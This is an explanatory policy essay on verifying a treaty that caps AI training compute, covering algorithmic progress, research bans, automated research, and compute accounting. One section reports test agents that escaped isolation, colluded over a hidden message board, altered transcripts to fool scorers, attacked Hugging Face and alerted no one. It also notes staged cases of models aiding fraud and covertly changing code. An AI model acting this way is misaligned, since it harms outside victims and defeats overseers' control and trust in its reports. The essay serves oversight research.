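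## Capability gains from better algorithms within declared compute

Even a verifier that knew exactly how much compute went into every model would not know how capable the models were, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of calculation. Researchers describe this with the idea of effective compute, which is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the methods behind it:

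E = *a* × C

Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year. A developer that trains one model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP today and another with the same amount in three years will truthfully declare the same figure both times. But methods will by then be 27 times as efficient, so the second model will be about as capable as one that would take 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today.

If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a capped run catches up with a present-day run *R* times its size after

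t = ln *R* / ln *g* years.

A developer could stay under a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, declare its compute truthfully, and still eventually train a model that matches one trained today with 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. This would take 5.7 years if algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 1.5 each year, 2.1 years at a factor of three, and 1.3 years at a factor of six.

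### Where the gains come from

Some gains come from the training method itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold. That single advance equaled roughly two years of average progress, and they worry that another like it could come with little warning.

Better data may matter even more. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Over the same period, developers replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text and text written by other models. Distillation, which trains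 one model to imitate another, can also save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities for 3 per cent of the compute. But distillation mainly helps a developer catch up with existing models.

Post-training adds to these gains. Epoch AI lists techniques that each usually improved performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would have. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, gained about a factor of ten on some science and mathematics tests.

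A developer can also spend more compute each time someone uses the model, a practice called inference scaling. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord warned that a rapid shift to it would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds. GovAI's version of the paper, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, makes the milder claim that the shift could "potentially undermine" these thresholds.

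Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the worry against public test results. To score 70 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens (fragments of words) of output. Models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. He concludes that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute in use to match the larger one, although his two token counts differ by only a factor of 14. Extra tokens also stopped helping beyond a certain point, and models with more training compute scored higher at every number of tokens. A training cap would therefore still limit what a model can do, though less tightly than the FLOP figure suggests.

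He worries more about developers who use a model's long and expensive answers to train a better model of the same size. Such answers are getting much cheaper to produce, but no one can tell from public data whether developers have made this cycle work. Writing the answers doesn't change the model's parameters, so the compute used would not count towards the limit under the draft treaty's definition of a training run.

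### How fast the gains arrive

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the most cited estimate, which is that better pre-training methods doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The estimate comes from statistical models fitted to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. It is equivalent to growth of about 2.7 times a year, which later work usually rounds to three. The estimate excludes gains from post-training, and Epoch AI reports a much wider interval with updated data.

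Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated a gain of about six times a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. As a check, they looked directly for models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute, which gave a central estimate of 10 times a year and a range of 2 to 400. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated 3.5 times a year in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. One quantity in their calculation came from only two families of models, and they advise caution about applying it to others.

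The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, the author draws a line through the models that reached it with the least compute so far. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Taking other evidence into account, the author expects it to fall about 20-fold over the next year. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who disputed parts of the analysis, agreed that threefold a year is too low for progress of this kind.

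"Catch-up" here means a fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. The rate of catch-up is the relevant one for the draft treaty at first, because the treaty's cap is lower than the compute used to build many existing models. Once capped models matched the best of those, developers would have no stronger model to learn from, and progress could slow.

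Epoch AI's later review of all these estimates gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, including post-training. Its author, who contributed to some of the estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The table uses the review's ranges, which are 95 per cent intervals for the first three rows and 80 per cent intervals for the other two.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Years until a 10²⁴ run matches a present-day 10²⁵ run |
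|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 2.1 (0.6 to 5.7) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 2 to 40 | 1.8 (0.6 to 3.3) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 2 to 50 | 1.3 (0.6 to 3.3) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1.0 (0.6 to 3.3) |
| MIRI, overall expectation | 20 | 2 to 200 | 0.8 (0.4 to 3.3) |

All these rates come from a period when developers also used far more compute every year, which a treaty would stop. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that this growth in compute may explain most of the measured progress. In its experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating this trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a more than 20,000-fold advantage. The paper attributes 88 per cent of the gains between 2017 and 2023, measured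 on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

If they are right, much of the past gain came from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, and efficiency under a fixed cap would grow more slowly than the table suggests. Epoch AI calculates from their results that efficiency would grow by a factor of 2.23 a year at 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, the capped run would need 2.9 years to catch up. But the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, and the experiments did not test improvements in data or post-training. Epoch AI also notes that models recently kept improving for a year with little growth in training compute. A cap may well slow the gains, but a verifier can't assume it would end them.

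### Which treaties the gains would violate

Under a treaty that only caps compute, better methods break no rule, so there is no breach to witness. A treaty could instead limit what models are able to do. A model that exceeded the limit would then be illegal, and an accurate declaration of its compute would not reveal it. Somebody inside the developer may know, however. Companies test their own models, and an employee who sees a score above a published limit has both the fact and the rule. The breach has no witness only if nobody has run the right test, or if the limit is too vague to compare with a score. (The verifier could also run tests of its own.)

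MIRI would have preferred to limit capabilities directly. Its draft limits compute instead because nobody can measure a model's capabilities until after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one.

The draft treaty bans research on new training methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose models or dramatically reduce the compute they need. This changes who can report a breach, because researchers who develop such a method know what it is for. Those who knowingly do the work take part in the breach, so they aren't insider witnesses in the strict sense, but colleagues who review their code or refuse to join them are. The treaty also lists approved techniques, so an engineer who finds an unlisted method in the code of a monitored run can recognise the violation without knowing how capable the model will be.

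New methods and better data could still escape notice under a research ban. Scher and colleagues concede that a search for an alternative to today's methods might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Developers spend billions of dollars on data, and much of the work consists of writing or grading examples. A contractor who grades answers to chemistry questions cannot tell whether the work will go into a permitted tool for chemists or a more capable general model.

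### Whether limits on compute also slow research

A compute limit might slow the search for better methods as well as training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) points out that researchers with more compute can run more experiments to validate their ideas. If the best ideas needed huge experiments, a cap would slow both training and the search for better methods, and the treaty might not have to restrict research at all.

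Barnett (2025, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*) found little support for the hope that limits on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Barnett, who also helped write the draft treaty, listed 36 innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original researchers used for each. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 at half speed could now perform in under a day. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute, often because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and could be checked without training a whole model.

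About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible even if nobody could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or more than eight H100s. The draft treaty's limits are looser, and MIRI estimates from the same data that the treaty's chip controls would have blocked only about a third of the innovations.

A University of Chicago team that reviewed past research was more hopeful. It found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply scale them up from small versions, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. An OpenAI researcher cited by Epoch AI likewise says that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

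The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Barnett gives every innovation the same weight, whereas Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the gains to just two. Barnett also counts only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm that an idea holds at scale. A method that took little compute to invent can therefore need much more to confirm. The compute behind new innovations has grown about 2.5 times a year, excluding those that needed almost none. If that continues, the median will reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. But researchers may use more compute simply because they have it, and Barnett expects that under a cap they would turn to experiments that need less.

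The verifier's best opportunity to detect a new method is the confirming stage, because inspectors who read the code would see the method in any run above 10²² FLOP on monitored chips. A developer could avoid these inspectors by using hidden chips. MIRI guesses that chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring worldwide. If one party held the equivalent of 10,000 H100s in one place, it could perform 10²² FLOP in just over half an hour.

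### Thresholds that fall over time

One response is to lower the threshold as methods improve. To hold capability constant, a limit that starts at T₀ has to fall to

T(t) = T₀ / *g*ᵗ

after *t* years. At three times a year, the draft's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² in 4.2 years. At six times a year it would take 2.6 years, and at ten times two years. The ban would then cover every run that the draft now allows with monitoring.

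Delay before the treaty begins uses up some of the margin, because algorithms improve in the meantime. Partly for this reason, MIRI set the limit below the compute of leading models. It imagined the agreement taking effect in one or two years. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after two years would be as effective as a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. If efficiency grew 20-fold each year, as MIRI more recently expects, the same run would be as effective as one of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

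Chips are a harder problem than the treaty's compute limit. Scher and colleagues note that the smallest cluster inspectors need to monitor shrinks at the same rate as the compute needed. If both fall by a factor of three each year, the draft's unmonitored allowance of 16 H100s would shrink to a single chip in about two and a half years. Eventually the rule would cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. One reader of MIRI's explanation suggested that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, which a single H100 running at full speed could perform in little more than a day. Whether or not that is plausible, the reader was surely right that such a low limit would be impractical to enforce.

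Someone also has to decide how fast to lower the threshold, and estimates of *g* disagree too much to settle this in advance. The treaty would allow dangerous models if the threshold fell too slowly and ban harmless work if it fell too fast. Monitored runs would at least provide evidence, because the draft lets the verifier examine models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and see how capable they are becoming.

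The draft has no fixed schedule for lowering thresholds. The head of its technical body can change a threshold at once if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China would initially be the council's only members, and each has a veto. A party that had secretly found a better method could therefore block the cut that would make the method useless. If thresholds instead fell automatically unless both parties agreed to stop the reduction, neither could block a cut alone, but both would be committed to a rate that may turn out to be wrong.

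Lower thresholds also don't affect models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download. The draft therefore separately limits further training.

### Restrictions on research

The other response is to slow the improvements themselves. The draft would require states to monitor some restricted research and prevent the rest. The restrictions also cover the design of more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

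Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". It would deprive the world of useful discoveries and put some scientific publication under government control. The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The government brought a case against a magazine in 1979 but dropped it before the Supreme Court could rule.

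Enforcement would depend heavily on knowing who the researchers are. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. Under the draft, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that might be doing banned research. MIRI compares the auditors to the two government inspectors stationed at every American nuclear power plant. States could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did with former Soviet weapons scientists from 1994.

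The weakest part of the plan is the definition of what it bans. MIRI says it does not yet have a good, specific definition of restricted research. Without one, a researcher may not realise that a project is restricted, and a state accused of cheating can plausibly deny it. The draft would let researchers ask a technical division for rulings and report accidental discoveries through a secure channel. It is also unclear whether the ban covers inference scaling. Its text covers training methods, while the commentary says it should extend to the algorithms that run a finished model.

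Even an imperfect ban could gain time. MIRI's gut estimate is that progress would fall to about a third of its current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI. If algorithmic efficiency now triples each year, it would then grow about 1.4 times a year, and it would take 6.3 years instead of 2.1 before a capped run could match a present-day run ten times its size. The threshold would still have to come down, but slowly enough for negotiators to keep up. The estimate assumes that people do the research, and MIRI expects verification to be harder once AI systems can do it.

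## Automated AI research and the falling number of human witnesses

The chance that someone reports a breach depends on how many people know about it, and AI systems now do a growing share of the work that people used to do. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could weaken whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence. They expect some people to remain even if AI replaces every engineer: the organisation's leaders, the staff who build and maintain data centres, and the people who oversee AI systems in use, especially if the rules require a lot of human oversight.

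That reply works well for hidden data centres, which will need builders and guards for some time. It is weaker for the breaches considered here. Leaders are the people most likely to make a false declaration, and a technician who replaces a failed chip can't tell whether the job running on it was part of a longer series. Overseers are better placed to tell, but how many there are and how closely they look depend on how much the developer lets its AI systems do alone.

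### How much of the work AI already does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of its own automation in September 2026. The company rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

Claude writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That share is a poor measure of how many human witnesses remain, because engineers still review the code, and a careful reviewer may understand a change as well as if they had written it. But review has become the slowest step, so Anthropic has a strong reason to automate it next.

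AI systems are also getting better at rerunning experiments. In one test, a model must reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities. If so, some people there know what the research is for, which a witness would need to know to report a violation of a ban on certain kinds of research. These people are probably fewer and more senior than those who used to run the experiments.

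These figures all come from the companies. Fist, Khan and colleagues point out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that much of the best information about automated research never leaves the developers, and that the law requires them to disclose very little of it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make developers report confidentially on catastrophic risks from the models they use internally. Another bill, introduced in June, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research.

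The Decoder reports that in one of Anthropic's scenarios, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A hundredfold reduction would leave three of the 287 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-4. With the illustrative *p* of 0.5 per cent, the chance that at least one of them reports a breach within a year would fall from 76 per cent to 1.5 per cent. A company might instead keep all its staff and take on a hundred times as much work, but far fewer people would still understand each project.

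### Fewer people in each kind of breach

Automation helps a violator most when the breach would otherwise need accomplices. If AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) maintain the logs and follow instructions, executives can have them alter the logs to match a false summary without recruiting the twenty engineers and administrators in the earlier example. The yearly chance that someone reports the breach then stays at 2.5 per cent instead of rising to about 12 per cent. Fewer people would also know the true figure to begin with, and an inspector who asks how long a run took may find that no human watched it.

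If a training run were divided into pieces, agents could write and run the software that joins them, which would remove the most likely witnesses. A record of each model's ancestors would also produce fewer witnesses. If each of the eleven pieces had one human supervisor instead of a team of ten, the chance that someone would report the violation within a year would be about 5 per cent instead of 42 per cent.

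The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on interviewing researchers and tracking where they work to enforce its restrictions on research, which is no use if the researcher is a program. People would presumably still decide what to look for, but they might ask only for a cheaper or more capable model. If AI agents achieved that with a banned training method and nobody read the code closely, even the executives might not know that the company had broken the treaty.

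### What OpenAI's staff missed in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems and meant each to work alone, without open access to the internet. But about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models and investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for ways to fool the automated scoring.

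The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. An automated alert about other activity had prompted an investigation, which found credentials that Hugging Face recognised from the attack.

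Some staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier. In late May, one team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, the staff on call traced an alert to a similar test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, made repairs and resumed testing two days later. The leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

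The people at OpenAI were in much the same position as the engineer who knows the true figure and the lawyer who knows the declared one. Several of them had evidence, but nobody put it together for weeks. The agents were also working inside tests that OpenAI had approved, so a declaration listing those tests would have been accurate about what the company meant to run but wrong about what was happening.

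The attack is only partly comparable to a treaty breach. Nobody at OpenAI wanted it, so nobody was trying to hide it from colleagues or inspectors, whereas a cheating developer would try to hide a breach. A large forbidden training run would also occupy many chips for weeks, which capacity planners might notice. But the attack had a victim outside the company, with its own logs and strong reason to go public, and a developer training a forbidden model in its own data centre would create no such victim.

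### Agents that refuse and report

Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require developers to train all automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report any they find. These agents could substitute for human witnesses because they would be present at every stage of the work and would have no job to lose.

Automated engineers might also be easier to trust with a developer's declaration. Baker and colleagues note that an AI auditor's memory can be wiped of confidential information, unlike a human inspector's. An automated engineer could likewise compare its own job with what the developer declared before its memory of the declaration is wiped. It would still depend on the developer to show it the real declaration.

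If 1,000 copies of one AI model knew of a breach, they might be little more likely to report it than a single copy would be, because they share the same training and are likely to stay silent together. If each copy instead had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the breach, a report would be almost certain.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not alert any human, although they often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some questioned whether it was ethical, and one decided not to take part. METR used AI to search all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human. These agents typically concluded that it wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it, and some raised the matter with the other agents instead.

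This suggests that an agent that can recognise wrongdoing won't necessarily report it, so developers would also have to train agents to report it. It was not a test of the proposal, since these agents had no reporting channel and no treaty to enforce.

Simulations also give reason to doubt that AI models would be reliable witnesses against their own developers. A report on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes staged scenarios in which leading models helped users commit fraud, covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Anthropic stresses that none of this happened in the real world.

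A reporting channel would also conflict with security. Since the attack, OpenAI has been isolating its agents more strictly and restricting their internet access, but an agent with no outside contact can't reach a verifier. The channel would have to be very narrow, perhaps a mailbox inside the data centre that agents can write to and only inspectors can read.

### False reports

Agents that report readily will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a developer's agents do 100,000 jobs a year that are relevant to the treaty, and they mistakenly report one in a thousand. The verifier would then receive 100 false reports a year even if the developer complied fully. A real breach involving 50 jobs would add only 50 true reports, even if every agent involved reported it.

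The verifier could look for several reports about the same project, but agreement among copies of a model is weak evidence if they all read the same misleading document, because they are likely to draw the same wrong conclusion. An agent that sees only its own job may also mistake a lawful experiment for part of a forbidden run. Similar mistakes are already common. One agent that METR used for its analysis overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets.

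Some false reports might be deliberate. A state could use them to try to provoke accusations against a rival, or a developer could produce many of them in the hope that inspectors would overlook a true one. The verifier should probably treat an agent's report as a reason to examine records or interview people, and never as proof of a breach.

### Who controls the training

The developer that might cheat also trains the agents meant to report it, and could leave out the reporting behaviour or remove it later. Baker and colleagues accept this, but reply that people would have to remove the behaviour, and any of them could become a whistleblower.

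The reply is correct but incomplete, because removing the reporting behaviour may involve very few people. According to OpenAI, only a small number of its staff used the internal model that drove the Hugging Face attack. If five people removed the behaviour, the chance that one of them reported it within a year would be 2.5 per cent, the same as for the five executives. Like the executives, they would have committed the breach themselves. A model that already had the behaviour should refuse to remove it from another model, but one that never had it could do some of the work.

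Colleagues who noticed the change might see nothing wrong with it, because developers often have good reasons to run models without their usual safeguards. OpenAI, for example, gave METR a version of the model without the normal cybersecurity filters, since METR could not have done its investigation with them on. An engineer who came across an agent that didn't report breaches could reasonably assume it was there for research.

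A treaty could require developers to declare every version that lacks the behaviour, which would give that engineer a declaration to compare with the facts. Published promises would help in the same way. Fist and colleagues want Congress to pass a law requiring transparency about the documents that set out the values and principles a company trains its models to follow. If such a document included a promise to report treaty breaches, any employee who saw a model without that training would know that something was wrong.

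### Records of what agents did

None of the agents reported the attack on Hugging Face, yet investigators could reconstruct most of it because OpenAI had stored records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Such records don't depend on an agent's willingness to report or on how the developer trained it. A witness must know both the declaration and the facts, but a verifier already has the declaration and can get the facts from the records.

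METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They worked out when agents found the message board, who gave instructions to whom and why agents joined the attack. Axios reports that Hugging Face had separately reconstructed more than 17,000 events. Records kept by two organisations are especially useful because a cheat would have to falsify both so that they match.

METR also checked how complete its records were by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the message board, although gaps in individual transcripts reduced the share it could see to a little over 90 per cent. A verifier could use the same method. If 5 per cent of messages had no matching record, a random sample of 100 would have a 99 per cent chance of including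 at least one of them, falling to 63 per cent if only 1 per cent had no matching record.

Agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts to try to fool the automated scorer. All the alterations METR found were small, obvious attempts, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

A verifier would have difficulty reading all the records. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR used AI for most of the analysis. This cost about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and reading 10,000 transcripts would cost about $3 million at that rate, so a verifier would have to choose samples. It would also need an AI it could trust to read them. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them.

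The most serious weakness is that OpenAI controlled the evidence. It chose the period under investigation, supplied the data and could redact the published report. At first it provided about 285 transcripts, and it supplied a much fuller set after METR pointed out gaps. METR also acknowledges that it wanted to encourage companies to allow such investigations, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. OpenAI cooperated throughout, which a developer that had broken a treaty would not do.

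Shortly before this investigation began, METR had called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder. A treaty would need stricter rules. It could require developers to keep agents' records for a fixed number of years and to send the verifier a digital fingerprint of each record as soon as the agent finishes. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. It doesn't disclose the contents, but it no longer matches if anyone changes the file, so it would expose later tampering while protecting trade secrets. It would not expose a record that was false from the start, or an agent for which the developer kept no record. To discover a missing record, the verifier would need to know how much work the chips had done.

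## Compute accounting and re-running of declared work

An AI chip can do only so much arithmetic in a day, so the number of chips in a data centre limits how much work anyone can have done there. Compute accounting compares that maximum with the work the developer declared. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of it, too little is left for a large hidden run. If it doesn't, the verifier knows something may be missing from the declarations, even if nobody inside the company has noticed.

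### What the chips could have done

The work that a group of chips does is

C = *N* × *F* × *u* × *t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *F* is the peak speed of each, *t* is the time, and *u* is their utilisation, the share of peak speed that they reach on average. Ten thousand H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, do about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. If the declarations for those 90 days add up to 2.5 × 10²⁵, about a fifth of the work is unexplained. That is 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly six times what the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for a single run.

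The developer may have an innocent explanation. Inspectors can count the chips, and the manufacturer publishes their peak speed, but utilisation depends on the program, the hardware and the skill of the engineers. Baker and colleagues cite values from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. The table shows how much utilisation matters in the example.

| Average utilisation | Work the chips did | Unexplained |
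|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (19%) |
| 50% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (35%) |

So a developer whose chips were merely a little slow could have declared everything truthfully.

Even a verifier that knew the utilisation well would struggle at this scale. An error of 5 per cent in the total is 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than a whole run at the 10²⁴ limit and about 150 times the size at which the draft's monitoring begins. Baker and colleagues expect measurements from outside the chips to work best where a small fraction of undeclared compute doesn't matter much, but the draft treaty is much stricter. The same percentage error also becomes more serious over time, because data centres grow and better algorithms get more out of the unaccounted-for compute.

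Balancing the account for fewer chips and shorter periods helps reveal smaller discrepancies. In the earlier example of a false declaration, executives reported a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP as 2 × 10²³. The missing 6 × 10²³ is only 2 per cent of what the large data centre did in 90 days, so a measurement error of 5 per cent would hide it. But the run occupied a thousand chips for nineteen days, and the declared figure is only a quarter of what those chips did in that time, a gap too large for any plausible measurement error. The verifier would need a registry that ties every job to particular chips and dates, and the method would work less well if the undeclared work were spread thinly over many chips or a long period.

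The account must also cover everything else that runs on the chips. A large developer uses many of its chips to answer customers' requests, and some data centres run weather models or simulate molecules. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such scientific work to other types of chip, or checking it with methods like those for AI training. Without either measure, the hours spent on this work can't be distinguished from hours spent on a secret training run.

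### Chip-hours, power and physical signatures

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare what the chips did with what the developer declared. The simplest is to count chip-hours. An electricity meter on each server can show when its chips were active, while seals and cameras guard against tampering. The example data centre has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, the declared work accounts for 17.6 million of them, which leaves 4 million, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 700,000.

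To be safe, the verifier would assume that declared work ran efficiently and therefore took few hours. This makes it harder for a developer to claim extra hours for a declared job, but it also makes an honest, inefficient developer look like it is cheating. Baker and colleagues propose helping such developers reach the assumed efficiency. Chip-hours are the most mature of the three measures, because cloud providers already record them for billing. Ansari rates these records as deployable now, though they leave out chips that a developer runs for itself.

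The second method estimates the number of operations from the electricity that the chips used. Every operation takes energy, so a verifier could in principle divide the total energy by the energy per operation. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data, the clock speed and how far the data has to travel. Baker and colleagues hoped in 2025 that a verifier could model this variation with small errors for any given type of work.

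That now looks optimistic. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much energy operations use on Nvidia A100s, an older data-centre chip. They then calculated how much hidden work power readings could fail to rule out, as a fraction of everything the chip could do at peak speed in the declared number format. In the worst case the fraction was 1.16, which can exceed one because the chip works faster in some formats than in others. This is an upper bound that real cheating may not be able to reach, but they also demonstrated hidden work of 0.41 that power readings would not have revealed.

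Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use lowers the bound from about 1 to 0.34, but only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed. No method of observing clock speed is ready for use. Kimpson and colleagues lower the bound to 0.059 by making further assumptions about the kind of work a cheat would hide and the power the chip draws for anything other than calculation.

In a large data centre, even that small fraction is a lot of computation. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s could do 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, and 0.059 of that is 4.5 × 10²⁴, more than four runs at the draft's limit. This is a rough guide, because the measurements come from individual chips of another model and nobody has yet worked out the bound for a whole facility. But it suggests that power readings can support the other checks but not replace them.

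The third method uses the pattern of current a chip draws. Training, inference (running a finished model) and idling each have a characteristic pattern, so the verifier can record the declared kinds of work and look for departures from them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one Nvidia H200 with a current probe clamped around its supply cable. Kimpson built the detector using only recordings of idling and inference, with no examples of training.

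It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. During 8.8 hours of declared work it raised one false alarm. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but if that rate held across 10,000 chips, there would be about 27,000 false alarms a day.

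Other tests in 2026 used detectors that had learned from labelled examples of training. According to Kimpson, Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 per cent accuracy from current readings, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent from the chip's own readings. Both detectors did much worse against some disguises that were not in their examples, with one detection rate falling to 43 per cent. A second check restored detection to at least 98 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's test. A detector that learns the declared work instead does not require the verifier to guess every disguise in advance, but it needs a recording of that work with no training in it. If the recording does contain training, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of failure. The verifier can test the detector by running some known training, although Kimpson found that this does not expose every bad recording.

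The results are impressive for a single chip running a very small model, but the operator in the test did not adapt its disguises to the detector. A more basic limitation for this kind of treaty is that the detector only distinguishes training from inference. It would help with a data centre that claims only to serve customers, but it would not show whether a developer had carried out a larger training run than it declared. For that, the verifier would need signatures fine enough to tell one training run from another, which these tests did not attempt.

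### Network taps and records made by the chips

Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data. Network taps could copy a random sample of it, and the verifier could check whether the sample fits the declared work. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but they would require redesigned hardware. Taps between servers are easier to fit but pick up less. Baker and colleagues estimate that either kind would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less if it kept everything. Nobody has yet found a way to tell from the sample exactly which program the chips ran.

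*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing the tap at the edge of the data centre, which avoids these problems. The device would take a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves and send only the fingerprints to the verifier. The verifier could later pick some of them and require the developer to produce the matching original data and show which declared work it belonged to. Optical splitters would let each side check the equipment without trusting a processor supplied by the other side.

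This would make a developer's records very hard to rewrite. But the tap covers only the boundary, so it reveals little about a model that the developer trains and keeps inside. The design also depends on the data centre having no other outside connection, which inspectors would have to ensure by other means. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, but they have not yet tested the design in hardware.

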